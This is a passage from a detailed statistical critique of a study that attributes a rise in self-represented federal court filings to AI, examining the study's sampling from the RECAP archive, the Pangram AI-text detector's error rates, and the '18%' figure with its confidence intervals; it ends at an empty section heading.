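A long-run average is the most sensible of the four baselines because it smooths out unusual years. But even the 59% partly depends on how much mass litigation the courts received in FY2025. New Jersey and South Carolina together had 13,297 more represented filings that year than in U.S. Courts' table for FY2024, about two thirds of the national increase in represented filings. The count of 18,280 additional pro se cases is much more reliable than the percentage.

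### New litigants, or people who dropped their lawyers?

More pro se cases could mean that AI brought in people who would otherwise not have sued, whom Shah and Levy call "entrants". It could also mean that people who would have hired a lawyer now file alone, whom they call "switchers". The distinction matters for judging whether AI has widened access to the courts, because switchers would have sued anyway.

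Shah and Levy use a simple economic model to show how AI could produce both. A person with a claim compares three options: hire a lawyer, sue alone or do nothing. AI reduces the effort of suing alone. The figures below are invented, but follow the model:

| | Person A | Person B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected award with a lawyer | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Lawyer's price | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Net gain with a lawyer | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
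| Expected award alone | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of own effort, before AI and with AI | $2,500, then $500 | $2,500, then $500 |
| Net gain alone, before AI and with AI | $500, then $2,500 | −$500, then $1,500 |
| Choice before AI | Hire a lawyer | Don't sue |
| Choice with AI | Sue alone | Sue alone |

A is a switcher and B is an entrant. Each adds one pro se case to the statistics, but A also removes one represented case.

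The formula that Shah and Levy derive from the model only describes people like A. They define V, the value of a lawyer to a litigant, as the improvement in the expected award plus the effort saved. The litigant hires a lawyer if V is at least the price p. If AI makes suing alone better by an amount a, then V falls by a, and the pro se share changes by

ΔPS = F(p + a) − F(p)

where F(x) is the share of people who file whose V, before AI, was below x. In the example, p is $8,000 and a is $2,000, so the formula picks out people whose V was between $8,000 and $10,000. A's was $9,500. These people were already suing, with lawyers. B's was $6,500, outside the range, and B was not among the people who file in the first place. Shah and Levy describe the people in this range as litigants who "enter", but under their own definitions they are switchers. The model allows for entrants, as they say, but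 the formula leaves them out.

The filing counts also don't show whether the additional self-represented cases came from people who would otherwise have used lawyers. Shah and Levy argue that represented filings stayed flat, so any loss of cases to self-representation must have been outweighed by new represented cases. That rules out 18,280 cases switching from represented to self-represented with nothing else changing, but it leaves many other possibilities open. Suppose a court has 1,000 represented and 100 pro se cases a year. Those counts will become 1,000 and 180 if 80 new people sue alone, or if 80 people drop their lawyers while 80 unrelated companies file suits through lawyers.

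Represented filings fluctuated from year to year, rising by about 43,000 in FY2023, falling by about 28,000 in FY2024 and rising by about 20,000 in FY2025. Each swing is larger than the entire increase in pro se filings over the long-run average, so a shift of several thousand cases a year from represented to pro se could easily go unnoticed.

In its critique, Georgetown Law faults Shah and Levy for treating both explanations as equally plausible without testing either. They haven't tested them, but they do lean toward new filers. Their paper calls the results "more consistent" with people newly deciding to file, and Levy said in the article *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that "More people are walking into court". A better test would be to check whether represented filings fell in the kinds of case where self-representation grew most, such as civil rights. A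 fall would suggest that people had switched from using lawyers to representing themselves. The paper's main text gives only pro se shares for these kinds of case, and a share can rise for either reason.

The counts are of cases, so even "more people" goes slightly beyond them. Someone who files five lawsuits in a year adds five to the total. Shah and Levy looked for repeat filers by matching last names and found that these filers contributed to the increase, but much less than new filers did. Common names make this matching unreliable, so the researchers are preparing better data on the parties. They also plan to identify the lawyers in each case so they can study whether self-represented litigants are replacing lawyers' clients.

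## How were the 1,600 complaints for the AI-text test chosen?

Shah and Levy needed the text of complaints to look for AI-generated writing, and PACER charges for those documents. They instead drew a random sample from the RECAP archive, which is free but has only documents that somebody has already bought or shared. Their sample is therefore not a random sample of all complaints filed in federal court.

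### From a random day to a complaint

For each calendar year from 2019 to 2026, the researchers repeated these steps until they had 200 complaints:

1. Pick a random day.
2. Pick a random civil case from that day.
3. Take the first document at docket entry 1.
4. Keep it if its description includes "complaint" or "petition", its Nature of Suit code is not a prisoner code, and the PDF has at least 500 characters of text.
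5. Remove the header that PACER adds automatically.
6. Send the whole remaining text to the detector, Pangram.

The sample includes 200 complaints from each year, so the early years are tested on as many complaints as the recent ones. The 2026 complaints span at most 79 days, because the abstract of 20 March already included the 18% figure. The midpoints of the 2025 and 2026 samples are therefore only about seven months apart, while those of other consecutive samples are a year apart.

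When a defendant moves a case from state to federal court, which is common, entry 1 is normally a notice of removal written by the defendant's lawyer, with the original complaint attached. CourtListener stores a long description of each docket entry, which covers the attachments, and a separate short description of each document, according to Free Law Project's *PACER Data APIs*, a guide for programmers. Shah and Levy don't say which description their filter searched. A search of the long one could let a removal notice through because the word "complaint" appears in the list of attachments.

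The prisoner filter unexpectedly removed no cases. Prisoner petitions made up about 18% of federal civil filings in FY2025, so a random sample of 1,600 cases should include roughly 280 of them. Either an earlier step had already excluded these cases, or the archive has almost no opening documents from prisoners, most of whom have no lawyer. The second explanation would mean that the archive has very few pro se filings.

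None of the filters removes mass litigation, although the researchers excluded it from their filing counts. Picking the day first limits its effect on the sample, because a day when law firms file a thousand near-identical suits is no more likely to be picked than any other.

### Quiet days count for more

Picking the day first also has a drawback, which Shah and Levy don't discuss. The following example is an analysis of their procedure with invented numbers. Suppose that a year has only two days, and that the archive has every complaint:

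| | Monday | Saturday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints filed | 95 | 5 |
| Complaints with AI text | 19 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| Chance of picking the day | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of picking a given complaint | 1 in 190 | 1 in 10 |

Each Saturday complaint is 19 times as likely to enter the sample as each Monday complaint. The true share with AI text is 21%, but the procedure gives 30% on average, halfway between Monday's 20% and Saturday's 40%. If no Saturday complaints had AI text, the true share would be 19% and the procedure would give 10%. The procedure can overestimate or underestimate the share, but the error disappears if people who file on quiet days use AI as much as everyone else.

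Real weekends have about as few filings as the invented Saturday. The Federal Judicial Center found that in 2018 the share of lawyers' filings made after 8 p.m. was 5.1% on weekdays, 18% on weekends and 5.3% overall. Those rates imply that only about 1% to 2% of lawyers' filings fall on weekends, though weekends are 29% of days. If the researchers gave weekend days the same chance of being chosen as weekdays, and the archive had a complaint from each weekend day they chose, about 57 of each year's 200 complaints would come from weekends.

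Lawyers would have filed most of those complaints, because they can file electronically at any hour, while many self-represented plaintiffs need a clerk to process their papers. So picking the day first probably reduced the number of pro se complaints in the sample, but it's unclear whether that raised or lowered the share of complaints with AI text. The researchers could have avoided the problem by drawing from a list of all the year's cases, or corrected it by giving more weight to complaints from busy days. They don't mention doing either.

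### What happens to handwritten and scanned complaints?

*Federal Courts' Electronic Filing by Pro Se Litigants* (Reagan, Giffin and Germano, 2022) reported that self-represented plaintiffs can seldom submit a complaint through the courts' electronic filing system. They bring or mail it on paper, or in some courts email it, and court staff add it to the docket. Reagan (2025) still counted 29 district courts that generally prohibited self-represented litigants from filing electronically and 54 that made them ask permission. Many complaints from self-represented plaintiffs are therefore scans, stored as pictures of pages.

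Optical character recognition (OCR) software recognizes the letters in an image and turns them into text. CourtListener extracts text with a tool called Doctor, which runs the OCR program Tesseract when a document needs it. *Extracting Text from Our Collection of PACER Documents* (2016), by the nonprofit Free Law Project, describes putting about a million image-only PDFs through OCR. A typed complaint that a clerk scanned should therefore come out readable, with some errors.

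Tesseract is designed for print, so a complaint handwritten on plain paper may produce gibberish or almost no text. The 500-character filter removes complaints with almost no text, but gibberish could pass it.

The federal courts also publish complaint forms for people without lawyers. A handwritten complaint on one of these forms would easily pass the 500-character minimum, since that is only about 80 words and the printed instructions are much longer. The detector would then be analyzing mainly the form's wording.

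These cases bias the result in opposite directions. Someone who writes out a complaint by hand is unlikely to have pasted in text from a chatbot, so removing handwritten complaints makes AI text look more common than it is. For example, the filter might well reject Donald Sauve's handwritten complaint and keep his AI-drafted one. Complaints on court forms make AI text look less common than it is if a litigant copied AI-written paragraphs into the blanks by hand, because the software may not be able to read the handwriting.

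Shah and Levy don't say whether they used CourtListener's extracted text or extracted it from the PDFs themselves. If they extracted it without OCR, some scans could have passed the 500-character minimum with no readable content. They describe applying this filter before removing the header that PACER stamps on every page, so the stamps may have counted toward the minimum. Each stamp is about 60 characters long, so nine of them would exceed it, and the average document in the collection had 9.1 pages in 2016. A blank document is very unlikely to be flagged, so any such cases would lower the measured share.

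### How documents get into the archive

Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, says the RECAP archive includes every unsealed federal case. The archive has the dockets for all of these cases, but it doesn't have all of the documents. On a typical day it gains around 100,000 docket entries and only thousands of documents. The dockets come largely from free court data that is collected automatically, but somebody usually has to pay for a complaint.

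The archive's best-known source of documents is the RECAP browser extension, which has about 30,000 users. When a user buys a document on PACER, the extension sends a copy to the archive. Many users are journalists, and Free Law Project calls the documents they contribute some of the most newsworthy in the country. A self-represented plaintiff's complaint against a landlord or a bank rarely interests a reporter.

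A second source started in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. According to LawSites' *Free Law Project Makes It Even Easier to Add PACER Documents* (2022), lawyers can add a special address to their PACER accounts so that the archive receives the same court notices they do, with the documents. A lawyer who files a complaint electronically gets such a notice, so the complaint can reach the archive immediately. A self-represented plaintiff who files on paper usually has no such account, and the defendant's lawyer joins the case after the notice of the complaint has gone out.

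Free Law Project also buys documents for paying clients, lets outside organizations collect them with its software, and runs social media bots that buy important filings. Its software tracks cases more closely when users follow them. All these routes favor cases that someone is watching, and most of the people watching are professionals.

Older complaints also had more time to enter the archive. Someone could have bought a 2019 complaint at any point over seven years, while one from March 2026 had a few weeks at most before the researchers drew their sample. The recent complaints in the archive are the ones that attracted attention quickly or came from lawyers using the notice system. Some of the change between years could therefore come from differences in how the documents reached the archive.

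Shah and Levy don't report how many cases they had to draw to find 200 usable complaints for each year. A falling success rate would suggest that the recent samples are more selective.

Pro se complaints are scarce in the archive, but there are still thousands of them. *The New Pro Se* used 12,842 from CourtListener, all from civil rights or "other statutory" cases filed between FY2018 and FY2025. Its quarterly averages imply roughly 160,000 filings by self-represented plaintiffs in all categories over those eight years, so the collection covers about 8% of them, but it still averages some 1,600 complaints a year. A separate test of pro se complaints, which Shah and Levy call difficult, therefore looks feasible with 200 a year, at least in those two categories.

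### Is 18% a lower bound?

Shah and Levy argue that the archive's bias makes their result conservative. The people who upload documents are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers, so the archive has too few complaints from self-represented (pro se) litigants. If these litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share of complaints with AI text must be higher than the sample suggests.

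The overall share is a weighted average of two groups. Let s be the share of complaints that are pro se, p the share of pro se complaints with AI text, and r the share of lawyers' complaints with AI text. Then

overall share = s × p + (1 − s) × r

The first two rows of this invented example show the argument working. In the third row it fails:

| | Pro se share (s) | AI text in pro se complaints (p) | AI text in lawyers' complaints (r) | Overall share |
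| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All complaints filed | 20% | 40% | 10% | 16% |
| Archive with too few pro se complaints | 5% | 40% | 10% | 11.5% |
| Same archive, but its lawyers use AI more than other lawyers | 5% | 40% | 16% | 17.2% |

In the second row, the archive understates the true share by 4.5 percentage points, which is the missing 15 points of pro se complaints multiplied by the 30-point difference between p and r. The shortage of pro se complaints would cause no error if p and r were equal, and the archive would overstate the true share if lawyers used AI more than pro se litigants did.

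The argument therefore holds only if p is larger than r and the complaints in the archive are typical of their group. Shah and Levy state the first condition as an "if" and don't test it.

#### Do self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers?

They probably do. Someone without legal training gains more from a drafting tool, and lawyers have professional reasons for caution. Shah and Levy note that the profession's strong norms and sanctions might discourage lawyers from using consumer chatbots, and that most district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing. But they also point to the many startups selling AI tools to law firms.

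A comparison with *The New Pro Se*, which tested only pro se complaints, hints that pro se litigants use AI more than lawyers do. After subtracting the rate before ChatGPT, it classified 9.8% of the complaints filed from ChatGPT's release to September 2025 as consistent with AI drafting. Shah and Levy's yearly rates for 2023 to 2025, when their sample included lawyers, average 5.0%. However, the two studies used different detection methods and different kinds of cases, so this is weak evidence.

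Lawyers use AI as well. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in New York State courts over a year in which judges dealt with invented citations or other false information in filings. Only six involved self-represented litigants. These counts don't give an error rate for either group, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI and checked properly.

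The sample also suggests that some of the flagged complaints came from lawyers. The 18% for early 2026 is 36 complaints out of 200. *The New Pro Se* reports that self-represented plaintiffs filed 22.3% of federal civil cases in the last quarter of FY2025. If the archive matched the courts, a sample of 200 would include about 45 pro se complaints, and 80% of them would have to be flagged to account for all 36. If pro se complaints were half as common in the archive as in the courts, the sample would include about 22, and at least 14 of the flagged complaints would have come from lawyers. So r is unlikely to be close to zero, and the difference between p and r may be smaller than the popular image of self-represented people using chatbots suggests.

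#### Are the archive's complaints typical?

This condition is harder to defend. Lawyers who install a browser extension or connect their PACER account to an outside archive may be more interested in technology than other lawyers, and so more likely to draft with AI. The third row of the table shows this case, in which the share measured from the archive is higher than the true share even though pro se litigants use AI four times as much as lawyers in general. The loss of handwritten complaints also raises the measured share.

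Another bias in the archive supports Shah and Levy. Rule 5.2(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure largely limits online access to filings in Social Security and many immigration cases to the parties and their lawyers. The archive will therefore have few complaints like the pro se immigration suits in Vermont, where AI drafting seems to have been common.

Pro se complaints might be overrepresented after ChatGPT's release if AI tools told users to upload complaints to CourtListener or install the RECAP extension. Shah and Levy say they could think of no other way this might happen. They tried to get several widely used tools to give this advice and failed. They call the testing anecdotal and don't name the tools or give their prompts. The negative result is still believable, because this would be strange advice for a chatbot to give unprompted.

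Complaints could also reach the archive in other ways. CourtListener offers alerts for new activity in a case, and Free Law Project says its programs regularly collect more PACER data on cases with an active alert. A self-represented plaintiff who sets up an alert could get more of their own case into the archive without uploading anything. Reporters and legal bloggers may also buy a complaint because it looks like a chatbot wrote it. Those purchases would select directly for AI text, though neither route is likely to outweigh the general shortage of pro se documents.

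As an estimate for all federal complaints, 18% is more likely to be too low than too high, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is a lower bound. Shah and Levy could largely test their first condition with data they already have. They could use each complaint's docket number to look up the IDB's code for self-representation, as they did with the docket entries, then report p and r separately and recalculate the overall share using the true proportion of pro se cases. With so few pro se complaints, the estimate of p would be rough, but it would show whether the difference between the two groups is large enough to matter.

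## How does the AI-text detector work, and how often is it wrong?

Pangram is a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text came from AI. Shah and Levy's 18% would be too high if Pangram flagged documents that people wrote without AI (false positives), and too low if it failed to flag documents that contain AI text (false negatives). Shah and Levy have good evidence that false positives are rare in complaints, but they did not measure how often Pangram misses AI text in them.

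### How Pangram Labs trained the detector

Pangram is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but it outputs a classification instead of text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how the company trained an early version:

1. Collect human writing. The pool had about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, when AI text was rare.
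2. Take a sample and have chatbots write a "synthetic mirror" of each document, on the same subject and of about the same length. For a review, the prompt gave the name of the business, the star rating and the number of words.
3. Train the network to tell the originals from the mirrors.
4. Run it on the rest of the pool and collect human documents that it wrongly flags.
5. Add those documents, with mirrors of them, to the training set and train again. Repeat until the results stop improving.

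The mirrors keep the network from relying on shortcuts, such as which subjects chatbots tend to write about. Steps 4 and 5 focus training on difficult cases and cut the false-positive rate on human documents kept out of training from 2.29% to 0.02%.

The pool included reviews, books, scientific papers, news and student essays, but the report lists no court filings. To test the detector on a kind of text it hadn't been trained on, Emi and Spero left all email out of the training and then ran the detector on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them and missed about 2% of AI-written imitations. Complaints may be just as different from Pangram's training text, and at a rate of 0.8%, it would wrongly flag about six in 800 complaints.

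The early version sorted texts into human and AI, which doesn't suit a draft that a person wrote and a chatbot revised. For version 3, Pangram had three commercial AI models edit human texts using 303 instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive", and trained the detector to estimate the amount of editing. According to Pangram, the score runs from 0 for fully human text to 1 for fully AI-generated text. It measures how much AI contributed, so a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance that AI wrote the text.

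### How it scores a long document

*Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of the detector released in January 2026. The detector can process 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, roughly 750 English words. Most complaints are longer, so the software divides them into overlapping windows and scores each one. Where a score is uncertain or neighboring windows get conflicting scores, it makes a second pass with smaller windows to find where human text ends and AI text begins. It then groups neighboring sentences with similar scores into segments.

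Pangram labels each segment as human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated. Light assistance includes grammar fixes and updated phrasing, while moderate assistance covers substantial rewriting or added content. According to Pangram's guide for programmers, researchers who send texts through its API, which lets other programs use the detector, also get the fractions of the whole document that are AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written.

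The software can't separate human from AI text in passages much shorter than 75 words. It also accepts at most 75,000 characters, or roughly 12,000 words. Shah and Levy say they sent each complaint in full, but don't explain what they did with any over this limit.

Emi and colleagues designed the detector so that a false positive is one-fifth as likely as a false negative.

### Which version did the study use?

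Shah and Levy don't say which version of Pangram's detector they used, but it was probably 3.1 or 3.2. They needed complaints from 2026 and had their result by 20 March, and Pangram Labs released version 3.1 on 16 January and version 3.2 on 27 February. According to Thai (2026), in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, the newer version catches somewhat more AI text with the same false-positive rate, so which one they used should make little difference to the number of false flags.

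Another possibility is that Shah and Levy used an older version of the API. They describe a "probability" that AI generated the text, and the older API had a field called "ai_likelihood". According to Pangram's migration guide, version 3 replaced that field with the AI-generated fraction, and the original interface classified a text by its first window only. If they used that interface, the study would have missed any AI text further into a complaint.

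Repeating the test exactly may no longer be possible. When Pangram 4 came out, The Decoder (2026) reported that version 3 would stay available until 30 September 2026.

### What counts as a hit

Shah and Levy count a complaint as a hit when Pangram finds a "strictly positive probability" that AI generated its contents. They can hardly mean any score above zero, because a score on a continuous scale is rarely exactly zero and nearly every complaint would then be a hit. More likely, they checked whether one of the fractions for the whole document was above zero. The result depends on which one, as these invented complaints of ten equal segments show, assuming that Pangram labels every segment correctly:

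| How the plaintiff wrote the complaint | AI-generated | AI-assisted | Hit if only AI-generated text counts | Hit if AI-assisted text also counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 0% | 0% | No | No |
| Alone, then had a chatbot polish two segments | 0% | 20% | No | Yes |
| Alone, except for one segment by a chatbot | 10% | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Entirely with a chatbot | 100% | 0% | Yes | Yes |

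Under either reading, a long complaint with one AI-generated segment counts the same as a complaint written entirely by a chatbot. The 18% is therefore the share of complaints with at least some text that Pangram attributes to AI. The share written mostly by AI is lower, unless every flagged complaint was mostly AI text. Shah and Levy could show the difference by publishing the fractions for the flagged complaints.

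The rule also gives long complaints more chances of a false flag. Suppose that Pangram wrongly flags a share f of human-written windows and that its errors are independent. The chance of a false flag on a human-written complaint with n windows is then

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written windows, a human-written complaint with ten windows has about a 1% chance of a false flag. Pangram reduces this problem by removing outliers after scoring the windows. Even so, an error rate measured on short passages may understate the error rate for complaints.

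### The 2025 comparison of four detectors

The error rates that Shah and Levy quote come from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). The two economists collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumé passages and 100 restaurant reviews. None was a legal document. They had four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a counterpart to every passage, and ran four detectors on all the texts.

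One of their measures is the chance that a detector gives a random AI passage a higher score than a random human one. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. The table shows each detector's worst and best results across the 24 combinations of text type and AI model:

| Detector | Worst | Best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0.9979 | 1.0000 |
| OriginalityAI | 0.9841 | 1.0000 |
| GPTZero | 0.9600 | 1.0000 |
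| RoBERTa (open source) | 0.3957 | 0.7845 |

A user has to choose a threshold to turn scores into flags. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Jabarian and Imas tried several thresholds, including the one that maximizes the true-positive rate (the share of AI texts flagged) minus the false-positive rate. For example, if lowering the threshold raises the true-positive rate from 96% to 98% and the false-positive rate from 0% to 5%, the difference falls from 96 to 93 points, so the higher threshold is better by this measure.

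Pangram's false-positive and false-negative rates were both essentially zero on medium and long passages and slightly higher on short ones. Shah and Levy summarize the results as a false-positive rate of essentially zero and a false-negative rate of 0.5% to 3.8%, depending on the threshold and AI model.

Those figures don't apply directly to the study. Shah and Levy's rule resembles the lowest possible threshold, which should mean more false positives and fewer false negatives than the thresholds in the comparison. The novel excerpts, the longest human texts, averaged 967 words, so most passages would fill only one or two of Pangram's current windows. Every passage was either fully human or fully AI-generated, but a complaint may mix the two. The comparison also came out four months before version 3.1. Jabarian and Imas expect detector performance to keep changing and recommend regular audits.

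### The check on 800 older complaints

The study itself provides better evidence of how often Pangram flags human writing as AI-generated. Half of its sample, 800 complaints, dates from 2019 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write one. Pangram flagged one of them, or 0.125%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02% to 0.7%.

Even that flag may be correct, because the complaint could date from after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. About 17 of the 800 complaints should date from the following month. Shah and Levy treat the flag as a false positive and don't give the complaint's date.

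This is strong evidence because these complaints came from the same archive as the later ones and passed the same filters, and Shah and Levy applied the same hit rule to both. They contain the numbered paragraphs, stock phrases and statutory quotations that might confuse a detector trained on essays and reviews. Emi and colleagues warn that templated writing is more prone to false positives and that extracting text from PDFs can introduce errors. If either problem were common in complaints, it should have shown up here. Pangram flagged 36 of the 200 complaints from early 2026, and a false positive rate of 0.7%, the top of the interval, would account for only one or two of them.

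Because the archive has few pro se complaints, the result mostly reflects complaints written by lawyers. If 60 of the 800 complaints were pro se and Pangram flagged none of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of pro se complaints it flags would still reach 6%.

The check also can't measure the false-negative rate, because the 800 complaints contain no AI text for the detector to miss. A detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect result on them. Measuring the false-negative rate on legal text requires complaints known to contain AI text.

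Shah and Levy could create AI-written complaints to test the detector, using the same method that Pangram Labs uses for training. They could take 200 of the older complaints and have popular chatbots draft new ones from the same facts. Pangram 4's API costs $0.05 per 100 words, according to The Decoder, so testing 200 complaints of 5,000 words each would cost about $500. A second set, in which chatbots only polish the original wording, would show how the hit rule classifies edited text.

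### What later tests found

Several 2026 papers tested Pangram on other human writing from before ChatGPT. For Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the texts were web pages that a public archive had saved between 2019 and 2021. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested version 3.2 on abstracts of academic articles. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used applications to a US master's program. The results depend heavily on what counts as a flag:

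| Test | Human-written texts | What counts as a flag | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and Levy | 800 complaints, 2019–2022 | Any AI text | 0.1% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 web pages, 2019–2021 | AI or mixed | 0.01% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | Score of at least 0.5 | 0% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | AI only | 0.0% to 0.1% a year |
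| Isley and colleagues | The same essays | AI or mixed | 1.4% to 2.8% a year |

The last row raises a concern about the study because Shah and Levy's rule, which counts any AI text, resembles one that includes mixed documents. At those rates, Pangram would have flagged 11 to 22 of the 800 older complaints. It flagged only one, so either complaints trigger fewer false flags than personal essays do, or the rule was stricter in practice than it sounds.

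Visokay and colleagues also show why a detector needs testing on the kind of text it will be used for. They ran a smaller, freely available Pangram model on the same 20,100 web pages. They had set it to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark, but it flagged 1,593 of these pages, or 8%, while the commercial Pangram 4 flagged two.

#### Human text that AI has polished

Karr and colleagues also had the AI model Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve the prose and make it sound more human. The rewrites kept the original ideas but changed much of the wording. Version 3.2 flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025.

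The detector could easily flag a complaint in the same way if someone wrote it and then asked a chatbot to improve it. In Shah and Levy's terms, that would count as a true positive, since the complaint would contain AI text. But the flag wouldn't show that the plaintiff needed AI to produce a complaint. A plaintiff who only wanted better grammar might have sued anyway.

#### AI text that Pangram misses

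Tests of how often detectors miss AI text gave widely varying results, and none used complaints. Pangram 3.2 missed fewer than 3% of the new abstracts that Gemini wrote from the articles alone. It missed more than 96% of the AI-written and AI-polished abstracts after Karr and colleagues ran them through a "humanizer", a tool for disguising AI text. Most plaintiffs have less reason than students to use such tools, though a lawyer who must certify AI use to a court might be tempted.

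Pangram is also less accurate on new AI models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that in March 2026, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of abstracts by the newly released GPT-5.4 as human, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Its performance had improved greatly by May, when the company acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been classified as human. GPT-5.4 was too new to have written many of the complaints in the MIT-USC study. But if Pangram is generally slow to recognize new models, it will miss more AI text in the most recent complaints, and the study will understate the rise in AI use.

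The study's broad hit rule should reduce the number of misses. When the research group Epoch AI tested detectors on AI text that imitated particular authors, Pangram missed 10.1% of the passages, or 6.1% if a "mixed" label counted as a detection. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 rated a French journal article 93% human, even though the article openly reproduced passages by ChatGPT. Some of those passages were in segments that Pangram labeled human with high confidence. The article would still count as a hit under a rule like Shah and Levy's, because Pangram found some AI content elsewhere in it.

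### Georgetown Law's objections

In its critique, Georgetown Law gives several reasons for calling AI-detection software "a suspect research method," but it doesn't mention the check on 800 older complaints, which answers some of those objections.

The critique is right that Pangram is proprietary and outsiders can't inspect it, but they can test it on documents whose origin they know, such as the 800 complaints. Secrecy is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to repeat the study, because Shah and Levy don't say which version of Pangram they used, and the company can withdraw that version.

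The study also relied on a single detector, Pangram, and detectors can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified 108 of 500 articles as human after Pangram's version 2 had labeled all 500 AI-generated. Nobody knows which detector was right about those 108 articles. Running a second detector on the complaints would have shown how much the study's 18% depends on the choice of Pangram.

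Georgetown Law is right that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite included no legal text. The 800 complaints do test the detector's false positive rate on legal text, and they test it better than a general legal benchmark would because they come from the same source as the study's data. They don't show how often the detector misses AI-generated legal text, so the objection still applies to false negatives.

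The critique's most serious objection concerns people who learned English as a second language. It cites Stanford research in which detectors disproportionately flagged non-native writers, who may be common among self-represented litigants. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the 91 English-test essays used in that research, none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. These are the company's own results. Its later model card (Pangram, 2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native English among the changes in version 3.3, which came out after the study. This suggests that there was still room for improvement.

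The 800 complaints are less helpful here because few of them are likely to be pro se. Still, a bias against non-native writers is unlikely to explain the result. If Pangram wrongly flagged 6% of pro se complaints, and 34 of the 200 complaints from early 2026 were pro se, in line with the 16.8% share in the courts in FY2025, there would be about two false flags out of 36. Non-native speakers also filed complaints before 2023, so a constant bias would have produced flags in those years too.

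The critique also cites research showing that detectors miss paraphrased AI text and are less accurate on documents that mix human and AI writing. Karr and colleagues' humanizer test confirms that Pangram can miss disguised AI text. But missed AI text would make the 18% estimate too low, so this objection doesn't support the critique's argument that Shah and Levy attribute too much to AI.

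## Where does "one in five" come from, and what is it a share of?

The "one in five" figure comes from a sample of 200 complaints that Shah and Levy drew from early 2026. Pangram flagged 36 of them, or 18%, which they round to "roughly one in five". One in six (16.7%) would have been slightly closer. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and by people without lawyers, and they don't report separate results for the two groups.

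| Calendar year | Complaints tested | Flagged | Share flagged | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–2022 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.7% |
| 2023 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 2024 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| 2025 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% | 7.0% to 15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 36 | 18.0% | 13.3% to 23.9% |

The paper gives only percentages for the individual years from 2023 on, but each year's sample has 200 complaints, so the number flagged can be calculated. The yearly counts add up to 66, the total that Shah and Levy report for 2023 to 2026. The 2026 count is 36, or exactly 18%, and one more flagged complaint would have made it 18.5%. The abstract's "more than 18%" is therefore wrong, though 404 Media and TechSpot both repeated it.

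The 18% also applies only to the newest complaints, filed in roughly the first eleven weeks of 2026. Across all 1,600 complaints, Pangram flagged 67, or 4.2%.

### How precise is 18%?

Another random sample of 200 complaints from the same archive would probably not have produced exactly 36 flags. Shah and Levy show this uncertainty as error bars on a chart, using the Wilson interval. They don't give the limits as numbers, so the ones in the table are calculated from the counts.

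The Wilson interval contains every true share that would make the observed result unsurprising. Suppose that the true share were 13.3%. A sample of 200 would then have about 26.6 flags on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 4.8. The observed 36 is 9.4 flags above the average, or 1.96 standard deviations, which is the usual cutoff for a 95% interval. If the true share were 23.9%, the average would be 47.8 flags and 36 would be 1.96 standard deviations below it. Any share between those two limits is compatible with the result. For a sample of n complaints with an observed share p, the limits are

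[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The simpler interval in introductory textbooks is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly when there are few flags. For 2023 it gives −0.4% to 2.4%, but a share of complaints can't be negative.

The result for early 2026 is compatible with a true share of one in five, one in six or one in seven. Narrowing the margin of error to about two percentage points either way would require roughly 1,400 complaints from 2026 alone.

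The flagged share probably rose from 2025 to 2026, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The difference is 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 14.3. The intervals for the two years overlap, but overlap is a poor test of whether a difference is due to chance. The evidence for an increase from 2024 to 2025 is stronger, with an interval of 2.0 to 12.0 points. From 2023 to 2024, the number of flags rose only from two to seven, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

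These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for the archive's unrepresentative mix of complaints or for mistakes by the detector.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

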